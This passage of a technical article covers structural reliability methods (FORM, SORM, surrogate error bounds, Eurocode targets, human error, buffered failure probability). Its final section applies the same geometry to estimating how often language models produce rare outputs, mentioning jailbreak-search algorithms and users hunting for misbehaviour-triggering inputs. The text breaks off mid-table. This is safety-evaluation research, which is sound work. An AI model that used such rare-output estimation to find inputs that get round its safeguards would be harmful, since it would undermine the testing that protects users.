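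The dependence on higher derivatives matters because a surface can have no curvature at all at the design point and still be far from its tangent plane where the samples are. One of their examples has a boundary of fourth degree. At β = 5, failure occurs when

u₁ ≥ 5 + (u₂² + … + uₙ²)²/3000.

Every κ is zero, so SORM gives the same answer as FORM. With ten variables that answer is about 17% too high, and with fifty it is too high by a factor of about 30.

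An engineer can't yet use the theorem to certify a calculation. Katsevich and Katsevich leave the constants unspecified, although they consider them straightforward to work out. Their conditions also exclude any structure that anyone would build. One requires β to be at least 72√d, which puts the first-order estimate of the failure probability, Φ(−β), below 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰. In one example, they conjecture that a restriction of this kind comes from their method of proof, not from the problem itself. The result is still valuable because it shows how the error grows with the number of variables.

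### Absolute and relative error

All of these bounds apply when G is known exactly. In practice the engineer has only an approximation of G, and the error in G causes an error in P.

Suppose the hanger has normal strength and load, and an approximate model gives G to within 0.1 kN. The exact and approximate models can disagree about failure only when the true G is within 0.1 kN of zero. The density of G never exceeds 0.08 per kN, so the probability that they disagree is at most 0.016. This bound on the absolute error is useless when the approximate model gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, because the true value could still be 1%. To get P to within 10% by this argument, the engineer would need to know G to within 0.0006 newtons.

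The density of G near failure is far lower, at about 10⁻⁶ per kN, so an error of 0.1 kN changes P by about 10⁻⁷, or 10% of its value. This bounds the relative error, which is what an engineer needs. In standard normal space, moving a flat surface by a small distance δ changes P by a fraction of roughly βδ. Rarer failures therefore need a more accurate model, but the required accuracy grows only in proportion to β, not 1/P.

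### A theorem for models solved on a mesh

Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2021), in *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models*, extended this argument from flat surfaces to convex ones. In their setting, G depends on the solution y of a differential equation,

−∇·(a∇y) = f,

which describes, for example, groundwater flowing through soil whose conductivity a varies randomly from place to place. One motivating case is a radioactive waste repository, where failure means that particles travel back to where people live. A computer solves the equation on a mesh whose cells have size h, which gives an approximate function G_h and an approximate failure probability P_h. The theorem is that for small enough h,

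|P − P_h| ≤ C hˢ P_h^FORM,

where P_h^FORM is FORM's estimate from the same mesh and s is the rate at which the error in G shrinks. If s is 2, halving the cells divides the bound by about four.

The theorem needs five main assumptions.

1. **A well-behaved equation.** The conductivity stays between two fixed positive numbers for every input, and it varies smoothly in space and with the inputs. This excludes lognormal conductivity, which has no upper limit and can come arbitrarily close to zero.
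2. **Uniform accuracy.** The error in G is at most C_FE hˢ, with the same constant C_FE for all inputs, including the most extreme.
3. **No concentration of probability.** The chance that G falls in a short interval is at most proportional to the interval's length. Li and Xiu's function that equals zero on half of all inputs violates this.
4. **Convexity.** The exact and the approximate failure domains are both convex and unbounded.
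5. **A surface that small errors can't move far.** The gradient of G is never zero on the limit-state surface, and it is never perpendicular to the direction of the nearest point on the approximate surface.

The proof also has five steps.

1. The two models can disagree only where G is within C_FE hˢ of zero. This gives an absolute bound, as for the hanger.
2. If G is linear, the density at the surface is at most a moderate multiple of P, so the bound becomes relative.
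3. For the differential equation, results from optimal control theory show that the exact and approximate surfaces are at most a constant times hˢ apart.
4. If the failure domains are convex, the probability between the two surfaces is at most C₄(n) times the probability of a thin flat layer at the distance of the approximate design point. The factor C₄(n) compares the area of a convex surface with that of a plane. It grows like √n, from 4.9 for ten variables to 13.5 for a hundred.
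5. The layer is flat, so step 2 applies to it, and this gives the theorem.

The bound limits the error as a fraction of FORM's estimate, not of the true failure probability P, and for a convex failure domain FORM's estimate can be much larger than P. For the outward-bending paraboloid, FORM's estimate was 14,000 times P, so an error of 1% of that estimate would be 140 times P. Wagner and colleagues say that a relative bound without the FORM estimate would still be of great interest.

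Only step 4 uses convexity. Without convexity, Wagner and colleagues prove only that FORM's estimate on the mesh approaches its estimate for the exact equation, with a relative error of at most a constant times hˢ. Refining the mesh therefore makes FORM's estimate converge, but possibly to a value that is wrong by a factor of thousands.

### How small is small enough

Their simplest test has one random input U. A quantity y starts at 1 and follows y′ = −Uy, and failure means that y exceeds 40 at time 1. The exact solution at that time is exp(−U), so P = Φ(−ln 40) = 1.13 × 10⁻⁴. They solved the equation with Euler's method, whose error is proportional to the time step, and with the Crank–Nicolson method, whose error is proportional to the step squared. Their formulas give the following failure probabilities.

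| Time steps | Euler | Crank–Nicolson |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 8 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 16 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 64 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 512 | 1.07 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ |

With four steps, Euler's method gives a result only 10% too low for an ordinary input such as U = −1, but its estimate of the failure probability is 165,000 times too low. The theorem holds only for small enough h, and this step size is too large. An engineer who used only one step size would see no warning, but running the model with two or three different step sizes would expose the problem.

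The other tests are boundary value problems with more variables.

| Variables | P | FORM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.71 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.08 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 3.38 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.66 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50 | 7.18 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁴ |

All four tests violate the assumption of uniform accuracy, because the error in G grows without limit for extreme inputs. The relative error in P still shrank at the predicted rate, although with fifty variables it did so only on the finer meshes. Wagner and colleagues conjecture that a similar theorem holds in such cases if one ignores inputs beyond some large distance from the origin, but they don't fully prove it. They also couldn't show that the failure domains with ten and fifty variables are convex. FORM's estimate was above the sampled one on every mesh, as it must be for a convex domain, but a non-convex domain could produce the same pattern.

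### Replacing the model with a fitted one

Numerical analysts can often prove how fast a mesh solution converges, but they can rarely do so for a surrogate fitted to a few hundred runs. Konakli and Sudret describe the usual check, which is to estimate the surrogate's mean squared error by cross-validation. This involves fitting the surrogate to part of the runs, testing it on the rest, and repeating with a different part left out.

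Write Ĝ for the surrogate. If its error were at most η for every input, then

Pr(Ĝ ≤ −η) ≤ P ≤ Pr(Ĝ ≤ η),

and the engineer could compute both ends by sampling the surrogate. For the hanger with η = 1 kN, the range would be about 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ if Ĝ had the same distribution as G.

A mean squared error m gives much less. It guarantees only that the error exceeds η with probability at most m/η², so the upper bound becomes

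P ≤ Pr(Ĝ ≤ η) + m/η².

The earlier hanger surrogate, which was 10 kN too high for every failing input, had a mean squared error of m = 10⁻⁴. With η = 1 kN, the extra term is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the true failure probability. A small average error therefore limits only the absolute error in the failure probability. To reduce the extra term to a tenth of P, m would have to be 10⁻⁷, or four billionths of G's variance. More random tests don't help much either, because ruling out large errors on one input in a million takes as many clean runs as ruling out failures that rare.

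Li and Xiu proposed running the true model where the surrogate is least reliable. In the procedure that *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* describes, the engineer evaluates the surrogate at every sample, accepts its classification as safe or failed wherever |Ĝ| is above η, and runs the true model on the remaining samples, which lie in what the paper calls the buffer zone. If the surrogate's error never exceeds η, every sample is classified correctly. For the hanger, 10⁸ samples would require about 230 runs of the true model with η = 1 kN and about 300,000 with η = 10 kN.

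This saving depends on a small maximum error, not just a small average one. With η = 1 kN, the surrogate that was 10 kN too high would still place nearly all the failures outside the buffer zone on the safe side, so the estimate would be about 35,000 times too low. Li and colleagues later avoided choosing η by running the true model on batches of samples, starting with those with the smallest |Ĝ|, until the estimate settled. With the same surrogate, this method would run the true model on about 300,000 safe samples before reaching the failures closest to the limit-state surface, and the estimate could appear to settle long before that.

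The 2026 method adds local surrogates inside the buffer zone and chooses new runs where they most improve the local fit. This reduces the number of true-model runs, but a fitted function now also classifies samples near the limit-state surface. The guarantee for those samples therefore also requires a bound on the local surrogate's maximum error.

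## What the computed probability means in engineering practice

Every error discussed so far is a difference between an estimate and the exact failure probability of a model. That exact probability can itself be far from the rate at which real structures fail. Design codes therefore use β mainly to compare structures rather than to predict how many will collapse.

### Target indices

The European standard for structural design, *EN 1990:2002*, sorts structures by the consequences of failure and recommends a minimum β for each class. The probabilities in the table follow from P = Φ(−β).

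| Consequences | Examples | β, 1 year | P, 1 year | β, 50 years | P, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Grandstands, concert halls | 5.2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.3 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Medium | Homes, offices | 4.7 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Low | Farm buildings | 4.2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

The one-year and 50-year values express the same level of safety if failures in different years are independent. That assumption is reasonable when the main threat is a storm, but wrong when the main uncertainty is the structure's own strength, because a weak beam is weak every year, and one that survives its first year will probably survive the next 49. *Target Reliability Levels in Present Standards* (Holický, Marková and Sýkora, 2014) points out that with full dependence β is the same for one year as for fifty. It also repeats an earlier suggestion that a β of 3.8 over 50 years corresponds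 more realistically to 4.5 for one year than to 4.7.

The international standard ISO 2394 uses a different table, which also takes account of how much extra safety costs. It comes from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, whose *Target Reliability* gives these values for one year:

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (10⁻³) | 3.3 (5 × 10⁻⁴) | 3.7 (10⁻⁴) |
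| Normal | 3.7 (10⁻⁴) | 4.2 (10⁻⁵) | 4.4 (5 × 10⁻⁶) |
| Small | 4.2 (10⁻⁵) | 4.4 (5 × 10⁻⁶) | 4.7 (10⁻⁶) |

The committee treats the middle entry, 4.2, as the most common case. For an ordinary office building, ISO 2394 therefore allows about ten times the yearly failure probability that EN 1990 does. The 1998 edition of ISO 2394 had a different table, with targets for the structure's whole life, whatever its length. Holický and colleagues call the standards' recommendations inconsistent.

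### From β to a design check

Most designers never calculate β. They multiply the loads by partial safety factors above 1, divide the strengths by others, and check that the reduced strength exceeds the increased load. EN 1990 recommends factors of 1.35 for permanent loads, such as a building's own weight, and 1.5 for variable ones, such as snow or people.

Its annex on reliability shows how to derive such factors from FORM. The ideal check would compare strength and load at the design point, but that point differs from one structure to the next. The code therefore fixes the sensitivity factors at −0.7 for the load and 0.8 for the strength (the opposite sign convention to the one used for the hanger). It sets the design load so that the actual load exceeds it with probability Φ(−0.7β), and the design strength so that the actual strength falls below it with probability Φ(−0.8β).

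For the hanger with normal strength and load, and a target reliability index of 4.7, the design load is 30 + 0.7 × 4.7 × 4 = 43.2 kN. The design strength must be at least this large and is 0.8 × 4.7 × 3 = 11.3 kN below the mean strength, so the mean must be at least 54.4 kN. If the code defines its nominal load as the load with a 5% chance of being exceeded, 36.6 kN, the partial factor for load is 43.2/36.6 = 1.18. The corresponding factor for strength, based on the value that 5% of hangers fall below, is 1.15.

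A hanger that just passes this check has β = 4.89, slightly above the target. The original hanger, with a mean strength of 53.75 kN, narrowly fails the check even though its β of 4.75 is also above the target. Fixed sensitivity factors can also make a design less safe than intended. EN 1990 permits them as long as the standard deviation of the load is between 0.16 and 7.6 times that of the strength. At the upper end of this range, with normal variables, a member designed for β = 3.8 has a β of only 3.03, and its failure probability is about 17 times the target.

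### Matching the buildings people already accept

The annex explains how to derive partial factors from FORM, but CEN notes there that most of the factors in the Eurocodes come from long experience of building. The draft of the standard's next edition, CEN's *Eurocode* (2020), describes how to use β to apply that experience to new rules. A code committee would proceed roughly as follows.

1. Choose a representative set of structures designed under the old rules, which people consider safe enough.
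2. Compute β for each of them, using one fixed set of probability distributions.
3. Take the average as the target.
4. Adjust the new partial factors until structures designed with them have β as close as possible to the target, using the same distributions as in step 2.

Errors in the distributions and FORM's approximation error both affect steps 2 and 4, so they largely cancel out if the old and new structures are similar. The committee can therefore use β even though nobody believes it gives the actual failure rate.

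The cancellation fails when the structures differ in what makes them uncertain. Suppose a second hanger uses a more variable material, with a standard deviation of 6 kN instead of 3 kN. If strength and load are normally distributed, it needs a mean strength of 64.25 kN to reach the first hanger's β of 4.75. If the load is really lognormal, the first hanger's β is 4.08 and the second's is 4.48, so the first would fail about six times as often, although the code calculation rated them equal. CEN therefore limits such comparisons to structures of the same material, with similar layouts and the same dominant loads.

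β varies even within one set of rules. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, assessed structural members designed to the Eurocodes in 20 countries, each of which may choose some of its own safety factors. Reliability varied rather widely, matching the recommended indices for the most common floor loads but falling below them in some other cases.

### Two loads with the same mean and variance

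The CEN standard EN 1990 calls the failure probability and its β "only notional values", which need not represent actual failure rates. One reason is that engineers seldom know the tails of the distributions they use. A structural member in *Reliability Required for Heritage Structures* (Holický, 2017) shows how much this uncertainty matters.

The member's strength is lognormal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and its permanent load is normal with mean 35 and standard deviation 3.5. The largest variable load in a year has mean 10 and standard deviation 5. Holický gives this load a Gumbel distribution, a common model for yearly maxima, but approximates the safety margin, strength minus loads, as normal. The margin has mean 55 and standard deviation 11.7, so the yearly failure probability is Φ(−4.69) = 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The corresponding 50-year β is 3.8, which is the target for homes and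 offices.

The next table compares a normal variable load with a Gumbel variable load that has the same mean and variance. The strength and the permanent load are as Holický describes them in both cases.

| | Normal load | Gumbel load |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a load above 20 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Yearly chance of a load above 25 | 0.13% | 1.2% |
| Yearly chance of a load above 40 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
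| Yearly failure probability | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| β for 50 years | 4.6 | 3.3 |

The Gumbel load raises the computed failure probability about 230-fold. The result is nearly seven times the probability from Holický's normal approximation of the margin. This sevenfold difference lowers the member from the reliability target for offices to the one for farm buildings.

Measurements would rarely show which distribution is right. With the Gumbel load, a typical failure happens at a variable load of about 43, more than six standard deviations above the mean. Thirty years of records have a 70% chance of containing no load above 25, let alone 43.

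CEN acknowledges that the calculations behind EN 1990's targets used normal distributions for variable loads "for simplicity", and that extreme-value distributions such as the Gumbel would be more appropriate. An engineer who uses a Gumbel load and compares the result with the target of 3.8 is therefore applying a stricter standard than those calculations did.

The error that the Joint Committee tolerates in the calculation method is small compared with a factor of 230. JCSS's *Reliability* does not allow an approximate method to overstate β by more than 5% of the target. At β = 3.8, the true failure probability can therefore be about twice the computed one, and at β = 4.7 about three times.

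### Computed probabilities and recorded collapses

*Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings* (Proske and Schmid, 2022) compares computed failure probabilities from 21 publications with records of collapses. The median computed probability, excluding earthquakes and other accidental events, was 1.06 × 10⁻⁵ per year. This was about three times the observed worldwide collapse rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, which excludes earthquakes and floods. Earlier comparisons for bridges, dams and retaining walls gave a factor of about two.

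Including earthquakes and floods raises the median computed probability to 6 × 10⁻⁴. Proske and Schmid estimate that these events multiply the observed collapse rate by 3 to 20, bringing it to between 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵. (They print the upper figure as 7 × 10⁻⁴, which doesn't match their factor of 20.) The computed median is then about 9 to 60 times the adjusted rate.

The computed values in Proske and Schmid's table range from 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ for a foundation to 0.2 for existing concrete structures, so we can infer little about any one calculation from the medians' agreement to within a factor of three. Proske and Schmid add that the 21 publications aren't representative of the building stock.

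The two numbers also refer to different events. A computed failure means that one limit-state function is negative at one place in one member, which may cause no lasting damage, whereas a recorded collapse means that all or part of a building came down. This difference raises the computed probability relative to the collapse rate, while leaving out human error lowers it, so the two effects may partly offset each other.

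*Comparison of the collapse frequency and the probability of failure of bridges* (Proske, 2019) reports a more encouraging result. The computed probabilities for real bridges agreed well with observed collapses, which had become rarer over time. The main cause of collapse was accidental loads, such as floods, which engineers can include in the calculation.

### Failures that start with a mistake

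EN 1990's targets don't cover human error, and the Joint Committee's values apply to structures "as designed (not as built)". A calculation for the hanger covers ordinary variation in the steel but not a drawing with the wrong diameter, a missing bolt, or a tenant who overloads the floor with safes.

Such mistakes account for most failures. *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) reviewed 216 publications and reported that many studies attribute 60% to 90% of structural failures to human error. *Analysis of subjective assessments of structural failures* examined 23 major accidents and also found that some form of human error was the dominant reason.

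Ren and colleagues question the 60% to 90% figure. Construction investigators often stop once they find a design or building error, without asking why it seemed reasonable to the person who made it or why nobody caught it. If a project has too little money for checking, more errors will go unnoticed, whoever works on it. The percentage therefore shows how often someone made a mistake, but not how many of those mistakes better engineers could have prevented.

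If 60% to 90% of the collapses in Proske and Schmid's worldwide rate also came from errors, the rate from all other causes would be 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year, and the median computed probability would be 8 to 32 times that rate. The comparison is rough because the percentages come from other samples and a few of the 21 publications model human error. But it suggests that the computed and observed rates differ by only a factor of three partly by luck.

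Making a structure stronger gives only limited protection against mistakes. Suppose that one hanger in 10,000 contains an error that halves its strength. Such a hanger has a 77% chance of failing, so the overall failure probability is 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the nominal 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. If the designer raises the mean strength by 10%, the nominal probability drops by a factor of about 350, to 2.9 × 10⁻⁹, but the overall probability drops only to 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, a smaller reduction than halving the number of errors would give.

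Engineers have tried to include errors in the calculation. Ren and colleagues trace an early approach to Rackwitz, who modelled errors as extra random effects in the existing reliability model. Bosshard objected that an error can change how the structure behaves, not just its parameter values. Nowak then listed four options: changing an input's distribution, adding an input, changing the limit-state function, or adding a new one. The last two require the engineer to anticipate the error. De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri instead estimate the effect of errors in each design task and combine the effects into a failure probability for the structure. Proske and Schmid list their results as 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻³, far above most code targets.

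The codes deal with errors through supervision, which does not enter the calculation of β. For farm buildings, EN 1990 lets designers check their own work. For offices it recommends a check by someone else, following the firm's procedures, and for grandstands a check by a separate organization. Inspection during construction has three similar levels.

### Equal probabilities, different severity

A failure probability also does not measure how severe the failure will be. A floor that sags a millimetre past its limit counts the same as one that collapses. *Beyond the design point* (Broccardo and Royset, 2026) proposes a second index that depends on how far G falls below zero.

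Broccardo and Royset start from the buffered failure probability, which Rockafellar and Royset introduced in 2010. It is the probability that G ≤ ȳ, where the threshold ȳ is set so that the average of G over all cases with G ≤ ȳ is zero. These cases include all the failures plus enough near misses to balance them, so worse failures require more near misses and raise the probability. They convert this probability to a buffered reliability index with the usual formula, −Φ⁻¹ of the probability.

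For the hanger with normal strength and load, ȳ is about 1.0 kN. Together, the hangers that fail and those whose strength exceeds the load by less than this amount have an average margin of zero. The buffered probability is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, compared with an ordinary failure probability of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, and the buffered index is 4.55 instead of 4.75.

Broccardo and Royset compare two systems with the same lognormal resistance, which has mean 60 and a coefficient of variation of 15%. One has a lognormal load and the other a generalized extreme-value load with a heavier tail. They chose the loads so that both systems have a failure probability of 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, or β = 3.486.

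| Load | β | Buffered index | Buffered probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 3.486 | 3.208 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Extreme-value | 3.486 | 3.194 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

They correctly conclude that the system with the lognormal load is safer, but the two systems' buffered probabilities differ by only 5%, far less than the uncertainty about either load's tail.

The difference is typically small with this measure. If G has an exponential tail, the buffered probability is e ≈ 2.72 times the ordinary one, whether the average failing structure falls short by 1 kN or 10 kN. The index therefore depends on the shape of the tail but not on its scale. In the design examples of *S-BORM* (2022), which optimizes structures for a target buffered probability, the ratio ranges from 2.3 to 3.3. To learn how severe failures are in kilonewtons, an engineer needs the average of G among failures. Broccardo and Royset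 also compute this average and use it to locate a typical failure in standard normal space.

Unlike the Hasofer–Lind index, the buffered index also depends on how the engineer writes G. Cubing an exponential-tailed G raises the ratio of buffered to ordinary failure probability from 2.72 to 4.93, although the same structures fail. This dependence is reasonable if G measures something that matters, such as metres of flooding, but if G is arbitrary, the index is too. Dahl and Huseby also see a practical advantage in the buffered probability, because standard nonlinear optimization methods can work with it directly.

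### Whether a nominal number is enough

Many engineers do not think β needs to predict a failure rate. *Reliability Requirements* describes risk as a comparative measure and a property of the analysis and its assumptions, not of the physical structure. A designer choosing between two similar beams needs to know which is safer, and a code committee needs new rules to be about as safe as the old ones. Millions of standing buildings are evidence that the whole procedure works, including its crude distributions, approximations and inspections.

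This defence is weaker when engineers use P to weigh costs. *Target Reliability II* (Köhler, 2025) explains the current ISO 2394 targets as the result of such a calculation, in which society chooses the β that minimizes the cost of building plus P times the loss from failure. The size of P matters in this calculation because a true probability ten times the nominal one has the same effect as a loss ten times larger. Errors would not change the best choice of strength if strengthening had no effect on the failures they cause. In the hanger example they do change it, because the extra 10% of strength prevents more than twenty times as many failures among hangers with errors as the nominal calculation predicts for all hangers together.

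Critics also object that a failure probability that leaves out human error makes structures look safer than they are. Proske and Schmid observe that other disciplines routinely compare computed and observed failure rates, while the construction industry often rejects the comparison. They are most concerned about developing countries with high collapse rates, which people often blame on human error and poor training. They argue that if that explanation is correct, a safety concept that excludes human error is of limited use there.

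Something without predecessors cannot be compared with accepted structures. CEN suggests explicit reliability analysis for new materials and for hazards outside the standard load rules. Without an existing design format to match, a code committee has to use the absolute targets, and errors in the assumed distributions no longer cancel. A harm threshold for an AI system would have the same problem. For structures whose failure would cost more than about ten times as much as their construction and cause very large losses, the Joint Committee gives no target β. It recommends a full cost-benefit analysis and warns that the conclusion might be not to build.

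## The same geometry used to estimate rare language-model outputs

AI researchers have used the geometry of the design point to estimate how often a language model gives a particular rare output. Wu and Hilton (2024) call this task low probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The task matters because a model may process far more inputs after release than anyone tested beforehand, and because users may look for inputs that make it misbehave.

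### A token that appears once in a billion inputs

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Wu and Hilton take the token with the highest logit as the output. They choose a target token and estimate the probability that it has the highest logit on a randomly drawn input. In the notation of structural reliability, G is the highest logit among the other tokens minus the target's logit, and "failure" means G ≤ 0. The target tokens are harmless stand-ins for harmful outputs, in a setting where the true probability can be measured.

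The tests used three small transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The eight input distributions included hexadecimal strings, Python code, English words and Spanish text. Each token of an input was drawn independently, so the "English" inputs were ordinary words in random order. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, to measure the true probabilities. They then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

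Each estimation method could use only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many random inputs, even a token with probability 10⁻⁵ has less than a 50% chance of appearing at all.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

One of their methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), looks for something close to a design point. It works on the model's final activation v, a list of 512 numbers that the model multiplies by a fixed matrix to get the logits.

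1. Run the model on n = 65,536 random inputs and record v for each.
2. Compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these activations, and rescale them as u = A⁻¹(v − μ), where AAᵀ = Σ. The coordinates of u have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. Statisticians call this whitening.
3. Find the shortest vector u for which the target token wins, and call its direction d.
4. Split each sample of u into a part a along d and a remainder b at right angles to it.
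5. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of the n² combinations in which the target wins.

The third step needs no further model runs. The target's logit exceeds another token's when a linear inequality in u holds, which is true on one side of a plane. The target has the largest logit where all 48,261 such inequalities hold, which is a convex region with flat sides. The algorithm starts from a point outside the region and repeatedly projects it onto the boundary of a randomly chosen inequality that it violates. Once the point satisfies all the inequalities, the algorithm shrinks it by 1% towards the origin and starts again. Because the region is convex, the search can't settle at a wrong point.

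The fifth step turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Suppose a and b were independent standard normal numbers and the target won when a + b exceeded 6√2, which has probability 10⁻⁹. The most likely way for this to happen is for both to be near 4.24. Each exceeds that value about once in 90,000 samples, so roughly that many samples probably include one with a large enough a and another with a large enough b. Finding both in the same sample would take about a billion samples. The computer can count the winning pairs without listing them all. For a given b, the values of a that make the target win form a single interval, so it can sort the a's and count how many fall inside.

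If the outcome depends on a alone, recombining doesn't help, because the rare value of a must still appear in the original samples. The boundary is then a plane perpendicular to d, so FORM is exact if the variables are normal. QLD helps only when a and b both contribute, and it helps most when they contribute equally.

### Where it departs from FORM

Whitening corrects only the means, variances and correlations, unlike FORM's change of variables. The shortest vector is therefore the most probable one only if the activations are jointly normal, which Wu and Hilton assume to motivate the choice of direction.

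QLD also uses only the vector's direction. FORM would convert the vector's length into a probability with Φ(−β), whereas QLD estimates the probability by counting samples. This makes QLD closer to line sampling, except that line sampling computes the probability along each line from the normal distribution and QLD computes it from the observed a's.

The likely source of error also changes, from the shape of the failure domain to the distribution of the inputs, which here are the model's activations. For a structure, the engineer usually assumes the input distribution and struggles to determine the shape, whereas here the model's last matrix gives the shape exactly. If the activations were normal, Φ(−β) would be an upper bound on the probability because the region is convex, although in 512 dimensions the bound could be very loose.

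### The results in 2024

Wu and Hilton compared QLD with three other methods.

- **Independent-token importance sampling (ITGIS)** draws each input token separately and favours tokens that raise the target's logit, according to its gradient.
- **Markov-chain importance sampling (MHIS)** changes one token at a time and favours whole inputs with a high target logit, so it can exploit combinations of tokens. Its steps come from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.
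- **Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD)** fits a normal distribution to G and estimates the tail from its mean and standard deviation, which is essentially Cornell's index from 1969.

They scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

This is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. An estimate ten times too high gives 1.4, and one ten times too low gives 6.7. The table shows the averages over the eight distributions. "Constant" means using the same best-fitting estimate for every token, which is about the best plain sampling could do here.

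| Layers | Constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best overall, and QLD came first in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Spanish text on the one-layer model. Even the best result for the four-layer model, a loss of 1.48, is equivalent to every estimate being 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low. QLD improved with many more samples, but its loss levelled off above importance sampling's. Wu and Hilton infer that the independence assumption limits QLD, since more samples would have fixed the other problem, an unequal split between a and b.

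They remained interested in QLD because importance sampling has to find an input that produces the target. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen hash, yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A method that doesn't need examples could also help in training, because developers could adjust a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output that no search had triggered.

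### Uncorrelated is not independent

The 2024 ranking did not hold when Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the comparison on the same models and distributions in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They improved QLD's results by fixing a bug in its search for the shortest vector, and they also changed the scoring.

Their main objection to QLD is that whitening removes correlation but not dependence. For example, suppose (a, b) is a random point on a circle of radius √2. Both coordinates have variance 1 and they are uncorrelated, but a + b can never exceed 2. If we shuffle the a's and b's as QLD does, about 7.5% of the recombined pairs have a sum above 2.2, so QLD would give an impossible event a probability of about 7.5%. The estimate can also be too low if large values of a and b tend to occur together, because shuffling separates them.

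In the experiments, QLD mostly overestimated token probabilities, and the overestimates were larger for rarer tokens. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to the heavy tails of real activations, in which a few dimensions can take extreme values.

### Splitting in activation space

Their alternative applies multilevel splitting, the idea behind subset simulation, to activations instead of inputs. It fits a probability distribution to 65,536 whitened activations, then draws 2,000 samples and ranks them by the target's score minus the highest other score. The top 40% set the next threshold, and the process repeats with successively higher thresholds. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 thresholds. Between thresholds, the Markov chain's steps favour more probable activations.

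This method still has the independence problem. Its default distribution treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent Student-t variables with five degrees of freedom, which have heavier tails than normal variables. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this and argue that an explicit assumption is at least easy to test and replace.

They tested it on twelve target tokens for each of three distributions, using the two-layer model, and counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. On hexadecimal strings, the default gave one. Ten degrees of freedom gave six, and a normal distribution, which FORM would need in this space, gave eleven. A joint Student-t distribution, in which the coordinates can be extreme together, gave none. Twelve tokens is a small sample, and the tail made much less difference for the other two sets of tokens.

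Repeating the calculation wouldn't have revealed the problem. In a separate test with five runs per token, the typical spread between runs was at most a factor of about 1.3, but the spread of the errors across tokens was a factor of 5 in the best setting and more than 1,000 in the worst.

Both activation-space methods may also count activations that don't correspond to any text, because real tokens can produce only certain activations. Parulekar and Liu reduce this risk by staying close to observed activations, but they don't remove it. The splitting method also took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each token.

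### How to score an estimate of one in a billion

Squared error is a poor measure of accuracy for such small probabilities. If the true value is 10⁻⁹, estimates of zero and 2 × 10⁻⁹ have the same tiny squared error, so both look excellent. The Itakura–Saito loss fixes this but is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the importance sampling methods often return. In 2024, Wu and Hilton therefore passed every method's estimates through a fitted curve, ap̂ᶜ + b, which replaces zeros with a positive number. They held out each token in turn to avoid overfitting, but fitting the curve still requires the true probabilities of other tokens, which someone estimating an unknown risk would not have.

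Parulekar and Liu instead use a loss that stays finite at zero,

p^(α−2) ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from p to p̂.

The integral adds up the penalty between the true probability and the estimate. A small ε keeps it finite, and α sets how much more the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate. The factor in front makes a tenfold error count about the same at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. If ε is zero, α = 2 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 penalizes underestimates and overestimates equally.

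| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

At α = 2, a method whose estimates are a thousand times too high on every token can score better than one that is exact on 99 tokens out of 100 and a thousand times too low on the other. The ranking of QLD and splitting therefore depends on α, as these averages over the eight distributions show.

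| Layers | α | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
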